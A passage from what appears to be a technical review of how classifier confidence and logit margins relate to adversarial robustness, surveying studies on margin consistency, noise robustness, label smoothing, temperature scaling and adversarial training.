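| CIFAR-10, two exceptions | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 | 64% and 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 87% to 93% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 83% to 90% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 82% to 89% |

In most of these networks, confident images tend to lie farther from the boundary. The two exceptions were both trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins directly. Neither is unusually weak, and the one with a correlation of 0.43 kept 63.89% accuracy under attack, the third-highest figure among the 19 CIFAR-10 networks in the first two rows. The CIFAR-100 network with the lowest accuracy under attack, 18.95%, still had a correlation of 0.83.

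The last layer does not explain the exceptions either. When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, the correlations rose only to 0.32 and 0.45. A small extra network, trained on the features of 5,000 images to predict their input margins, reached correlations of 0.57 and 0.62. The features therefore contained information about the input margin that the logit margin did not capture.

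These differences affect how well the margin works as a warning. Catching 95% of the images that a change of 8/255 could flip also meant flagging between 12% and 33% of the robust images for the margin-consistent CIFAR networks, and about 83% for the two exceptions.

No single confidence threshold works for every network. For one CIFAR-10 network, flagging margins below 1.20 (a confidence of at most 0.77) was enough to reach the 95% detection rate. For another, the flagged margins had to extend up to 11.04, where confidence is above 0.9998. A prediction with 0.99 confidence would pass the test in the first network but fail it in the second, which was also the less robust of the two.

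### Why a Lipschitz constant is not enough

A Lipschitz constant does not guarantee margin consistency, because it sets only an upper limit on how fast the margin can fall. A guarantee also requires a lower limit on that rate.

Suppose every image's margin falls by between 5 and 10 per unit of distance on the way to the boundary. An image with a margin of 4 is then between 0.4 and 0.8 from the boundary, and an image with a margin of 1 is between 0.1 and 0.2 from it, so the first is certainly farther. But an image with a margin of 3 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 away, so it might be farther than the image with a margin of 4. The closer the lowest and highest rates of fall are to each other, the fewer pairs have an uncertain order.

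Ngnawé and colleagues propose that margin consistency arises when the feature extractor preserves distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. In their measurements, the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example correlated with the distance between the two images' features, which correlated with the logit margin. These correlations support the explanation but do not show why only some training methods produce such a feature extractor.

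They also point out a risk from very long training. Once a network has fitted all its training data, further training tends to gather the features of each class around a single point, a state called neural collapse. If all cat images had identical features, they would all have the same logit margin, however far each was from the boundary. In practice the collapse is incomplete, and the remaining differences between the features may preserve the ranking. It is still unknown how much of the ranking survives as networks approach full collapse.

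Margin consistency has since been applied to medical images, but without testing whether the margin tracks input distance. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) report correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation for a classifier of lung tissue slides, which they describe as agreement between the features and the logits. A linear layer connects the two, so these correlations don't cover the step from pixels to features. Because of that step, two images with equal margins can lie at different distances from the boundary in input space.

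### Networks without adversarial training

Ngnawé and colleagues studied only adversarially trained networks because ranking images by their distance from the boundary is of little use when an attacker can change the predicted class of nearly every image. In an ordinary network, some images may still lie farther from the boundary than others, but even the farthest can be too close to be safe.

Yan and Weng (2025) report in *RAT* that the median distance to the boundary in an ordinary ResNet-18 was 0.00089 for correct predictions and 0.00017 for wrong ones, measured by the largest change to any pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.00089 is less than a quarter of one brightness level and about 35 times smaller than 8/255. Adversarial training with changes of up to 0.001 raised the medians to 0.0033 and 0.0005.

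In both networks, misclassified inputs lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Mistakes also tend to have lower confidence, so this is indirect evidence that more confident inputs lie farther from the boundary in ordinary networks too. Similarly, Qin and colleagues found that average confidence was higher among images that were harder to attack.

However, saturation can exaggerate any link between confidence and distance from the boundary. Yan and Weng estimate the distance by moving along the sign of the cross-entropy gradient until the prediction changes. For a very confident image, this gradient may round to zero, and the image would then seem far from the boundary only because the search failed.

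Confidence also doesn't measure how steep the logits are. Asante and colleagues propose a way to estimate this that takes little compute. They alter an image in a way that preserves its class, for example by flipping or shifting it, and divide the change in the logits by the change in the pixels. If the altered image lies within the neighbourhood of interest, this ratio cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant. A high ratio therefore proves that the logits are steep somewhere nearby, but a low ratio doesn't rule this out, because the logits may be steeper in another direction.

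### Random noise instead of the worst direction

An input's distance to the boundary is the distance in the most damaging direction, and the boundary is much farther away in most other directions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the distance in many directions around test images and found that it varied less in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one. A measure of stability that averages over directions can therefore rank images differently from one based on the worst direction, especially in ordinary networks.

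*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses such an average, the share of noisy copies of an image that keep the original label, which is like the vote share in randomized smoothing. Two images can both have an adversarial example nearby even if 99% of one image's noisy copies keep their label and only 1% of the other's do.

For a linear model with two classes, the share is

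$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the boundary, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, 0.2 from the boundary, and add noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ to every pixel value. The noise has a length of about 2.8, fourteen times the distance to the boundary. Yet it flips only about 3 copies in 100,000, because almost none of it points towards the boundary. An attacker needs a change of only 0.2.

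For a deep network with many classes, Han and colleagues approximate the logits by straight lines around the image. For each rival class $i$ of the predicted class $t$, they compute

$$\frac{z_t - z_i}{\sigma\,\|\nabla_x (z_t - z_i)\|}$$

and combine these values in a way that avoids counting noise twice when it crosses two boundaries at once. This replaces about 10,000 runs of the network per image with a calculation that is far faster.

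Softmax confidence can be written in terms of the same logit differences:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{-(z_t - z_i)}}$$

However, it does not divide them by the steepness or the noise level. In a linear model where all the logit differences have the same steepness $k$, dividing by both is equivalent to using a temperature of $T = \sigma k$. At that temperature, confidence equals an approximation of average-case robustness by Han and colleagues that replaces the normal distribution with a simpler S-shaped curve.

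Even here, confidence at the matching temperature only approximates the share of noisy copies that keep their label. In the earlier linear model at scale 10, an input 0.1 from the boundary had a confidence of 0.731. For noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, the matching temperature is exactly 1, but the true share is 0.841. Raising the scale to 100 increases the confidence at temperature 1 to 0.99995 but leaves the share at 0.841. The matching temperature is now 10, so confidence at temperature 1 greatly overstates the stability.

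Trained networks do not meet these conditions. For ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Han and colleagues found no strong correlation between confidence and average-case robustness. The correlation grew but remained mild when they penalised large input gradients during training, which makes a network more robust. Saturation may partly explain why the correlation is weak. Their CIFAR-10 network had high confidence on most images, and with little noise most images also had a robustness near one, so neither quantity varied much.

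They support their case with another test that is harder to interpret. They selected the 25 most and 25 least robust images in each CIFAR-10 class and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. Its accuracy on held-out images was 92%, compared with 58% when they selected the images by confidence instead. The robust images tended to be brightly coloured, with an object that stood out from its background. The test shows that robustness to noise has more visible causes than confidence does, but it doesn't measure how well confidence predicts robustness. Each accuracy also rests on only 50 images, a tenth of the 500 selected.

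### Mild changes to ordinary photographs

For each image, Kalita and Singh measured the share of six mild changes that left the predicted class the same, which they call label stability. The changes, which they also used in their conformal certificate, included a slight rotation, a little blur and JPEG compression. Most of their networks used features learned on ImageNet and a newly trained last layer.

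The rank correlation between logit margin and label stability ranged from 0.40 to 0.68, with a mean of 0.55. Controlling for confidence reduced the mean to 0.07. The margin therefore adds little information about stability once confidence is known, as expected for two measures computed from the same logits. This result does not show that confidence is unrelated to stability.

The flip inequality helps explain the 0.55. In the convolutional networks, the distance that the mild changes moved the logits was almost unrelated to the margin (rank correlation −0.02), so the images that flipped were mostly those with small margins. Confident predictions are therefore more stable under these changes.

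Kalita and Singh also tested whether stable predictions are more likely to be correct. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the convolutional networks with fixed features, confidence scored 0.876 and label stability 0.700. Their consistency score, which combines label stability with how little the confidence moves, reached 0.819, but it needs seven runs of the network per image instead of one.

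Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, label stability scored 0.508, while the margin still scored 0.773. Among images with similar margins, how far the logits moved scored only 0.515 at separating correct from wrong predictions. On clean images, checking whether a prediction survives a mild change therefore adds almost nothing to what the confidence already indicates about correctness. Averaging the probabilities over several altered copies did help, scoring 0.939 on 14 networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.920 for plain confidence.

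### Noisy and attacked images

Confidence is less useful when the input is already distorted. Kalita and Singh tested the same 14 networks on images with 19 kinds of corruption. Overall, confidence and the consistency score detected mistakes about equally well (0.835 and 0.828). On the four kinds of noise, the consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11.

Noise also inflated confidence the most, to an average of 38 percentage points above accuracy. Blurring the noisy image was the most useful check, scoring 0.878 on its own, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise.

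Adding the stability measures to a confidence-based detector improved its score on noisy images by 0.067 when its training data included other kinds of noise, but by only 0.002 when the data included every family of corruption except noise.

Attacks reverse what confidence usually indicates. Kalita and Singh ran ten-step PGD on the 14 networks and measured the chance that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one.

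| Score | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, added noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Movement of the features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

At the largest limit, the network was nearly always more confident on an attacked image than on a clean one, but its prediction on the attacked image was usually less consistent under the six changes. Within a single network, the more confident group was therefore less stable. When noise was the only change (third row), the attacked images looked more stable than the clean ones at the two larger limits. The same confident mistake can persist under faint random noise but change when the image is rotated, blurred or compressed.

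*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) takes the opposite view of attacked images. It argues that an attacker with a limited budget must end up near the boundary, so a small margin is a sign of an attack. After an attack of Euclidean size $\delta$ crosses the boundary, the margin is at most $\sqrt2 L\delta$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. With $\delta = 0.5$, this limit is 0.71 for $L = 1$, which corresponds to a two-class confidence of 0.67, but 71 for $L = 100$. A network with steep logits can therefore make a confident mistake close to the boundary.

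A low margin identifies adversarial examples from attacks that stop just past the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues used such examples to estimate distances, and in every network nearly all of them had margins below the threshold for fragile images.

An attacker who knows about the consistency check can try to pass it. Kalita and Singh added a term to the attack that rewards stability under the six changes and tested the modified attack on four networks with a limit of 8/255.

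| Weight on stability | Attacks that change the class | Clean vs attacked, consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With the largest weight, the altered images looked more stable than clean ones, but few of them fooled the network. This suggests that nearby mistakes that are also stable under mild changes are hard to find. The middle row is less reassuring, because the attack succeeded almost as often and the detector became noticeably worse. Kalita and Singh tried only one form of this attack, with 20 steps, and do not claim adversarial robustness. A better search might weaken the trade-off between fooling the network and looking stable.

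### Stable but wrong

A prediction can also be stable and wrong without any attack. Kalita and Singh tested networks on retinal scans from four classes: two diseases, drusen (small deposits under the retina) and normal eyes. A ResNet-18 with fixed features was right for 62.9% of the scans but kept its prediction in 91.3% of the stability tests. One of the six changes tested, a rotation, left these small images unchanged, so the figure for the other five is about 90%.

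Poorly suited features do not fully explain this, because a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on retinal scans had a label stability of 95.3% but was right only 75.3% of the time. An imbalance in the training data explains more. Normal eyes made up 47% of the training scans and drusen only 8%, whereas the test set contained equal numbers of all four classes. The network with fixed features recognised 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable as its other predictions.

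Kalita and Singh corrected for the imbalance by adding to each class's logit the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the test set to its share of the training set. This raises the drusen logit by about 1.77 relative to the normal logit, so drusen overtakes normal if normal led by less than that. Across all the retinal networks they tested this way, the share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%. The correction closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

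They then reproduced the same problem on purpose by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training data and training a new last layer. The network correctly classified only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its predictions for them still stayed the same under 82% of the mild changes. The predictions were stable because training had biased the network towards the common classes, and small changes to a photograph don't alter that bias.

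### Rewording, compression and rounding in language models

The results for mild image changes suggest that confident answers should also be more likely to survive a reworded prompt, because people who reword prompts are not usually searching for the most damaging wording. *ProSA* (2024), an early study of prompt sensitivity by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, found that higher confidence went with more stable answers.

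*Guarding the Meaning* found a similar pattern when it tested the guard model ShieldGemma 9B on paraphrased texts. Paraphrasing changed the model's labels far less often for texts with more decisive scores than for texts with scores in the middle range.

Compressing a model or rounding its weights changes the logits even when the prompt stays the same. If the model always picks the most likely next token, the flip inequality implies that small rounding errors will not change a one-word answer with a large margin.

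Long answers are less stable because one changed token can alter everything that follows. If each of 200 tokens independently has a 99.9% chance of staying the same, the whole answer has only an 82% chance. The smallest margin in the answer is a better sign of instability than the average confidence, which can be high even when a single close choice decides the outcome. Rewording a prompt can also move the logits much farther than rounding does, and an attacker can choose the wording that moves them most.

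### Confidence as a substitute for a certificate

A good enough correlation between confidence and distance from the boundary can be useful even without a guarantee for each input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the computationally heavy certificate from randomized smoothing with a rule that needs little computation. In its simplest form, the rule accepts an input if the top class's score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on unlabelled images so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs are both accepted and given a different predicted class by an attack of limited size.

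The method has to account for attacks that raise the score. For Euclidean changes of up to 0.14, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ and an error limit of 5%, one of its formulas requires an error rate of about 2.7% or less on the noisy calibration images. The bounds from randomized smoothing then guarantee that no attack within the 0.14 limit can push the error rate above 5%.

On ImageNet, the faster rule accepted 56.11% of images after one run of the network, while the full certificate accepted 70.06% after 1,950 runs. Both needed another 50 runs to choose the label. As with Kalita and Singh's certificate, the 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so up to about 9% of the accepted ones could be flipped without breaking the guarantee.

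Confidence can be used this way even if it does not cause stability. A photograph of a clear object against a plain background may get high confidence and lie far from the boundary because both depend on how easy the object is to recognise. Training the network to give higher probabilities would not make any photograph clearer, so the correlation between confidence and distance across images cannot predict how such training would change the boundary.

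## Training experiments: does changing confidence change robustness?

To learn how confidence affects the decision boundary, researchers have to change how a network trains. One theory predicts that high confidence harms robustness because training images that the network already classifies confidently have almost no further influence on the boundary, so the boundary may stay too close to them.

### How confident examples lose their influence

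The slope of the loss shrinks as the probability of the true class rises, so images that the model classifies correctly with high confidence have little influence on training. With two classes and other things being equal, 500 images with a true-class probability of 0.999 together influence a training step as much as one image with a probability of 0.5.

Nar and Sastry (2019), in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, connect this with a requirement from control engineering. An algorithm that estimates unknown quantities needs signals that stay strong until the estimates are correct. If the signals fade too quickly, the error can reach zero while the estimates are still wrong. With cross-entropy, a correctly classified example's contribution to the gradient fades exponentially, and the examples nearest the boundary soon dominate the gradient.

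Nar and Sastry trained a two-layer network to separate clusters of points in a plane, using either cross-entropy or squared error. In all six random starts they show, cross-entropy put the boundary much closer to the points than squared error did. Vanishing gradients can't fully explain this difference, because the gradient of squared error also vanishes once an output reaches its target. But squared error penalises outputs beyond the target, so the logits cannot keep growing. Nar and Sastry also prove that if a two-layer network converges under squared error on sufficiently varied data, the training step size limits the network's Lipschitz constant.

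*Improving Neural Network Robustness via Persistency of Excitation* (Sridhar, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to set the learning rate. Sridhar and colleagues report significantly more robust networks at similar accuracy, with and without adversarial training. Their method doesn't target confidence, so this is only indirect evidence about its effect on robustness.

### A boundary that stays too close

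Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, identify a different problem, which remains however long training continues. Suppose one class consists of the point (11, 1) and the other of the point (9, 1). The best straight boundary is the vertical line at 10, which is 1 away from both points. Gradient descent on cross-entropy instead approaches the line

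$$x_1 - 5x_2 - 5 = 0$$

which is only $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.196, from each point. The second coordinate is 1 for both points, so it is useless for telling the classes apart. But the solution that training approaches has the smallest possible sum of squared weights and squared bias, and a weight of −5 with a bias of −5 has a smaller sum of squares than a bias of −10 alone. The confidence approaches one during training, while the input margin settles at a fifth of the best possible value.

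In general, if the points share the fixed coordinates $\Delta_k$, the margin is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\gamma^2 + B^2\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the best possible margin and $B$ is the bias. The more directions in which the data do not vary, the smaller this limit can become. Nar and colleagues found such directions in the features of a network trained to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10. The last layer received 84 features per image, but with one common training method they varied in only two directions.

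Their remedy, differential training, takes an image $x$ from one class and an image $y$ from the other and penalises

$$\left(w^\top\phi(x) - w^\top\phi(y) - 1\right)^2$$

Test accuracy was 94.65%, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy, and gradient attacks needed much larger changes to fool the network. An earlier version applied a logistic loss to the same pairs. Nar and colleagues prove that this version finds the largest margin for a linear classifier, but it failed to produce a large input margin in their networks. They suggest that the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant had stayed large. Even a wide margin in feature space may therefore not protect an image.

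Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Stationary Point Losses for Robust Model*, attribute thin margins to training's ability to keep lowering the cross-entropy by enlarging the last layer's weights instead of moving the boundary. In a toy example, they trained a two-layer network to separate two classes that lie along line segments. With cross-entropy, the boundary stayed close to some of the points while the low-confidence band around it kept narrowing.

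They add a term that makes excessive confidence costly. With two classes, one version of the loss is

$$-\ln p + \eta\left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right)$$

For $\eta = 1$, this loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of about 0.81. Gao and colleagues prove that if every training example reaches such a minimum, the boundary passes midway between the features of any two examples from different classes. As with differential training, this doesn't place the boundary midway between the images themselves.

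In tests by Gao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a related loss raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD with changes of up to 8/255 from 0.14% to 50.96%. The 50.96% is probably too high. In another of their tests, doubling the permitted change to 16/255 lowered accuracy only from 47.8% to 46.7% under ten-step PGD, but from 39.7% to 26.7% under 50-step PGD. The ten-step attack therefore missed many adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues used only gradient attacks, so masking may also explain part of the remaining gain. On a set of clothing photographs, the same loss raised accuracy under PGD only from 0% to 5.4%.

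### Gradient descent and the largest margin

The argument about enlarging the weights shows that cross-entropy can approach zero with many different boundaries, but not which boundary gradient descent will approach. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a linear classifier without a bias term can separate the training data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest input margin.

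This happens because an example's gradient fades as its margin grows. Late in training, an example with a logit margin of 10 contributes about 1/150 as much to the gradient as one with a margin of 5. The examples nearest the boundary therefore determine almost the whole update, and each update moves the boundary away from them. In this setting, fading gradients lead to the widest margin, although Nar and Sastry blame them for thin margins.

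The margin approaches its maximum very slowly. After $t$ steps, the loss is roughly proportional to $1/t$, but the gap between the current and the largest margin is proportional to $1/\ln t$. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of 1,000 while the gap only halves. In practice, training may stop, or rounding may reduce the gradient to zero, long before the boundary reaches its final position.

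The result also depends on the details of training. If the classifier has a bias, gradient descent treats it as another weight, which explains the poor boundary in the example with the points (11, 1) and (9, 1). Soudry and colleagues give an example where Adam reaches a different boundary. For deep networks, their theorem covers only special cases, such as training the last layer on fixed features.

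Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the size of the last layer's weights doubled and the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes. They did not measure how longer training affected adversarial robustness.

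In a network with hidden layers, a large margin relative to the size of the weights does not guarantee a large distance between the inputs and the boundary. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that the two can conflict in two-layer ReLU networks when the training inputs have $d$ coordinates and length $\sqrt d$, and are nearly perpendicular to one another.

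A network can classify such data robustly by giving each training example its own hidden unit. Flipping any prediction then takes a change to the input proportional to $\sqrt d$. But gradient descent with infinitely small steps does not find this network. Once the network being trained classifies all the training examples correctly, it approaches a solution in which a much smaller change flips every one of those predictions.

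The harmful change is the same for every example, apart from its sign. To fool the network on an example from one class, the attacker subtracts a small amount of every training example in that class and adds a small amount of every example in the other. With $d$ input coordinates and $m$ training examples split fairly evenly between the classes, the length of this change is proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$. For 10,000 coordinates and 2,500 perpendicular examples, the length is about 2, up to a constant factor, while the inputs have length 100.

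The proof requires that the training set be small relative to the number of coordinates, or that only a limited number of examples lie exactly at the margin. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same kind of change worked on much larger training sets. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for data in well-separated clusters, where the trained network classifies new examples well but is not robust.

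Multiplying all the weights by a constant can bring either the robust or the fragile network arbitrarily close to full confidence on the training data, so confidence does not explain the difference in robustness in this setting.

### Raising the temperature during training

Training at a higher temperature makes confidence grow more slowly. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina and colleagues used this to defend text classifiers. They report that it improved robustness to attacks not used in training, whether alone or combined with adversarial training. They also show that extreme confidence can create false robustness, but they regard this gain as genuine.

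Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, tested the method on images by training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures and attacking each trained model at temperature 1, with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

| Training temperature | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, 20-step PGD | Accuracy, Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
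| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Most of the gain under PGD does not reflect real robustness. At a training temperature of 50, Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to 36.13%, so the true figure is far below 93%. It may be well below 36% too, because this version of the attack was weak. It left the ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy, whereas PGD reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

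When a network is trained at a higher temperature, its logits grow to compensate, as in defensive distillation. The deployed network is therefore likely to be more confident than an ordinary one. Its gradients can still underflow in an attack at temperature 1, contrary to Xuan and colleagues' argument that such an attack leaves the gradients at full strength. They concede that the robustness doesn't extend to targeted attacks.

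A different training temperature may still move the decision boundary. In plain gradient descent, training at temperature $T$ is equivalent to training at temperature 1 with the last layer's initial weights divided by $T$ and its learning rate divided by $T^2$. At temperature 50, the last layer learns 2,500 times more slowly relative to the rest of the network, so the feature extractor has to change more to fit the training data. Any real gain could therefore come from better features instead of lower confidence during training.

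Testing robustness on ordinary image corruptions, such as noise and blur, requires no attacker, so masking cannot distort the results. Raising the training temperature from 1 to 30 increased accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 72.53% to 74.93%. The gain is small, and accuracy on unaltered images rose as well.

### Label smoothing and logit squeezing

Label smoothing trains a classifier toward a fixed confidence below 1. With a smoothing strength of 0.2 and ten classes, the target is 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at a logit margin of $\ln(0.82/0.02)$, or about 3.7, and a larger margin increases it. Logit squeezing instead adds a penalty on the size of the logits.

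*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) tested both methods with and without random noise added to the training images. The table gives the MNIST results for label smoothing, with each pixel changed by up to 0.3.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing only | 99.36% | 0.00% |
| Noise only | 99.09% | 11.24% |
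| Label smoothing and noise | 99.20% | 76.81% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% |

Label smoothing alone provided no protection. It made the logits less steep but also shrank the logit margins, and the estimated distance to the boundary fell slightly. Logit squeezing alone also left 0% accuracy under attack.

With noise, however, label smoothing made a large difference. This may be because the network has to reach nearly the same moderate margin on every noisy copy of an image, which requires logits that change little between copies. With ordinary labels, the loss is almost zero whether the margin is 10 or 30, so the logits can remain steep. If so, the benefit comes from flatter logits around the image, which the limit on confidence helps to enforce.

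Stronger attacks reduced the gains on photographs. Under 20-step PGD, a CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing and noise had 52.30% accuracy, compared with 45.84% for an adversarially trained network. With 1,000 steps, the first network's accuracy fell to 40.94%, and Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the adversarially trained network was more robust against such attacks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with logit squeezing and noise fell from 37.08% under seven steps to 26.00% under 200, while a network with weak, two-step adversarial training fell from 20.08% to 16.50%.

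One of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with label smoothing and noise shows a clear sign of gradient masking. Its accuracy was 33.89% under 20-step PGD but 2.04% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, which should be the weaker attack. Most of the other networks resisted the one-step attack better, but this exception shows why accuracy under PGD alone cannot establish that these methods work.

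### Smaller logit margins, larger input margins

Adversarial training lowers confidence without any explicit penalty on it. Shafahi and colleagues found smaller logit margins in adversarially trained networks, and Grabinski and colleagues found lower confidence across their 71 pairs of networks.

Such networks can still be more robust, because the estimated input margin is the logit margin divided by the logit margin's steepness. For an attack that limits the change to each pixel, the steepness is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the logit margin's gradient with respect to the input. The networks in the table are hypothetical.

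| Network | Logit margin | Two-class confidence | Steepness | Estimated input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | almost exactly 1 | 2,000 | 0.01 |
| Adversarially trained | 2 | 0.88 | 40 | 0.05 |

The second network's logit margin is ten times smaller, but its steepness is 50 times smaller, so its input margin is five times larger. An attack limited to 8/255 (about 0.031) could change the first network's prediction but not the second's. Shafahi and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks, where adversarial training reduced the steepness much more than the logit margin. For their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this estimate predicted 54.97% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, close to the measured 56.22%. On MNIST, where the permitted changes are larger, it predicted 56.73%, far below the measured 95.25%.

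Confidence falls because the network keeps making mistakes on the attacked training images, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a two-class network gets 75% of these images right and is equally confident on all of them, its average loss is lowest when that confidence is 0.75. Lower confidence can therefore result from training on harder images, and need not be what makes the network robust.

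Within an adversarially trained network, a larger logit margin still predicts greater robustness. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks were 41.5% accurate under attack and the ordinary ones 0%. Most of the adversarially trained networks' logit margins were below 5, with many close to zero, but the images with the largest margins were much more likely to withstand an attack.

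Adversarial training also changes which images receive high confidence. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images in each class by confidence. For 11.8% of images, the ranks from an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one differed by more than half the length of the ranking. Between two adversarially trained networks, only about 1.1% of images differed this much. The adversarially trained networks ranked images of objects on plain backgrounds higher. Applying a single temperature to an ordinary network's logits could not reproduce this change in ranking.

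### Calibration and robustness

Lowering confidence improves calibration only if the network was overconfident. Qin and colleagues found more overconfidence on easily attacked images, so measuring robustness can help identify where confidence needs correcting. But good calibration is not evidence of robustness, as two well-calibrated networks trained by Chiron and colleagues illustrate.

A poorly calibrated network is not necessarily fragile either. Their network with a Lipschitz limit of 1 had a higher certified accuracy than the less robust of those two, although its average confidence was 23 percentage points below its accuracy. The Lipschitz constant and the training loss affected robustness in ways that the calibration error did not reflect.

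### Can an experiment change confidence alone?

Each of these training experiments changes more than confidence, because a new loss or temperature also changes the features, the logit scale and the position of the boundary. Fitting a single temperature to each network after training would remove differences in overall logit scale, but not in the features or in which images receive high confidence.

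Lower confidence is not enough to make a network robust. Label smoothing alone lowered the target confidence but left accuracy under attack at 0%. Lower confidence may not be necessary either. Seguin and colleagues found that late in adversarial training, the largest logits on the training images had become high, as in ordinary networks, while the networks remained robust. On test images, however, most of the largest logits stayed low.

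Seguin and colleagues came closest to holding confidence fixed. They used distillation, training a new network to reproduce an adversarially trained network's logits on unaltered images, and the new network learned some of the original's robustness. In some versions, they kept the highest logits for each image and randomly shuffled the others among the remaining classes. This left the target confidence unchanged, because the softmax uses the same set of numbers. Yet small changes to the targets could weaken or remove the new network's robustness. The robustness depended on how the logits were distributed among the wrong classes, which confidence does not measure.
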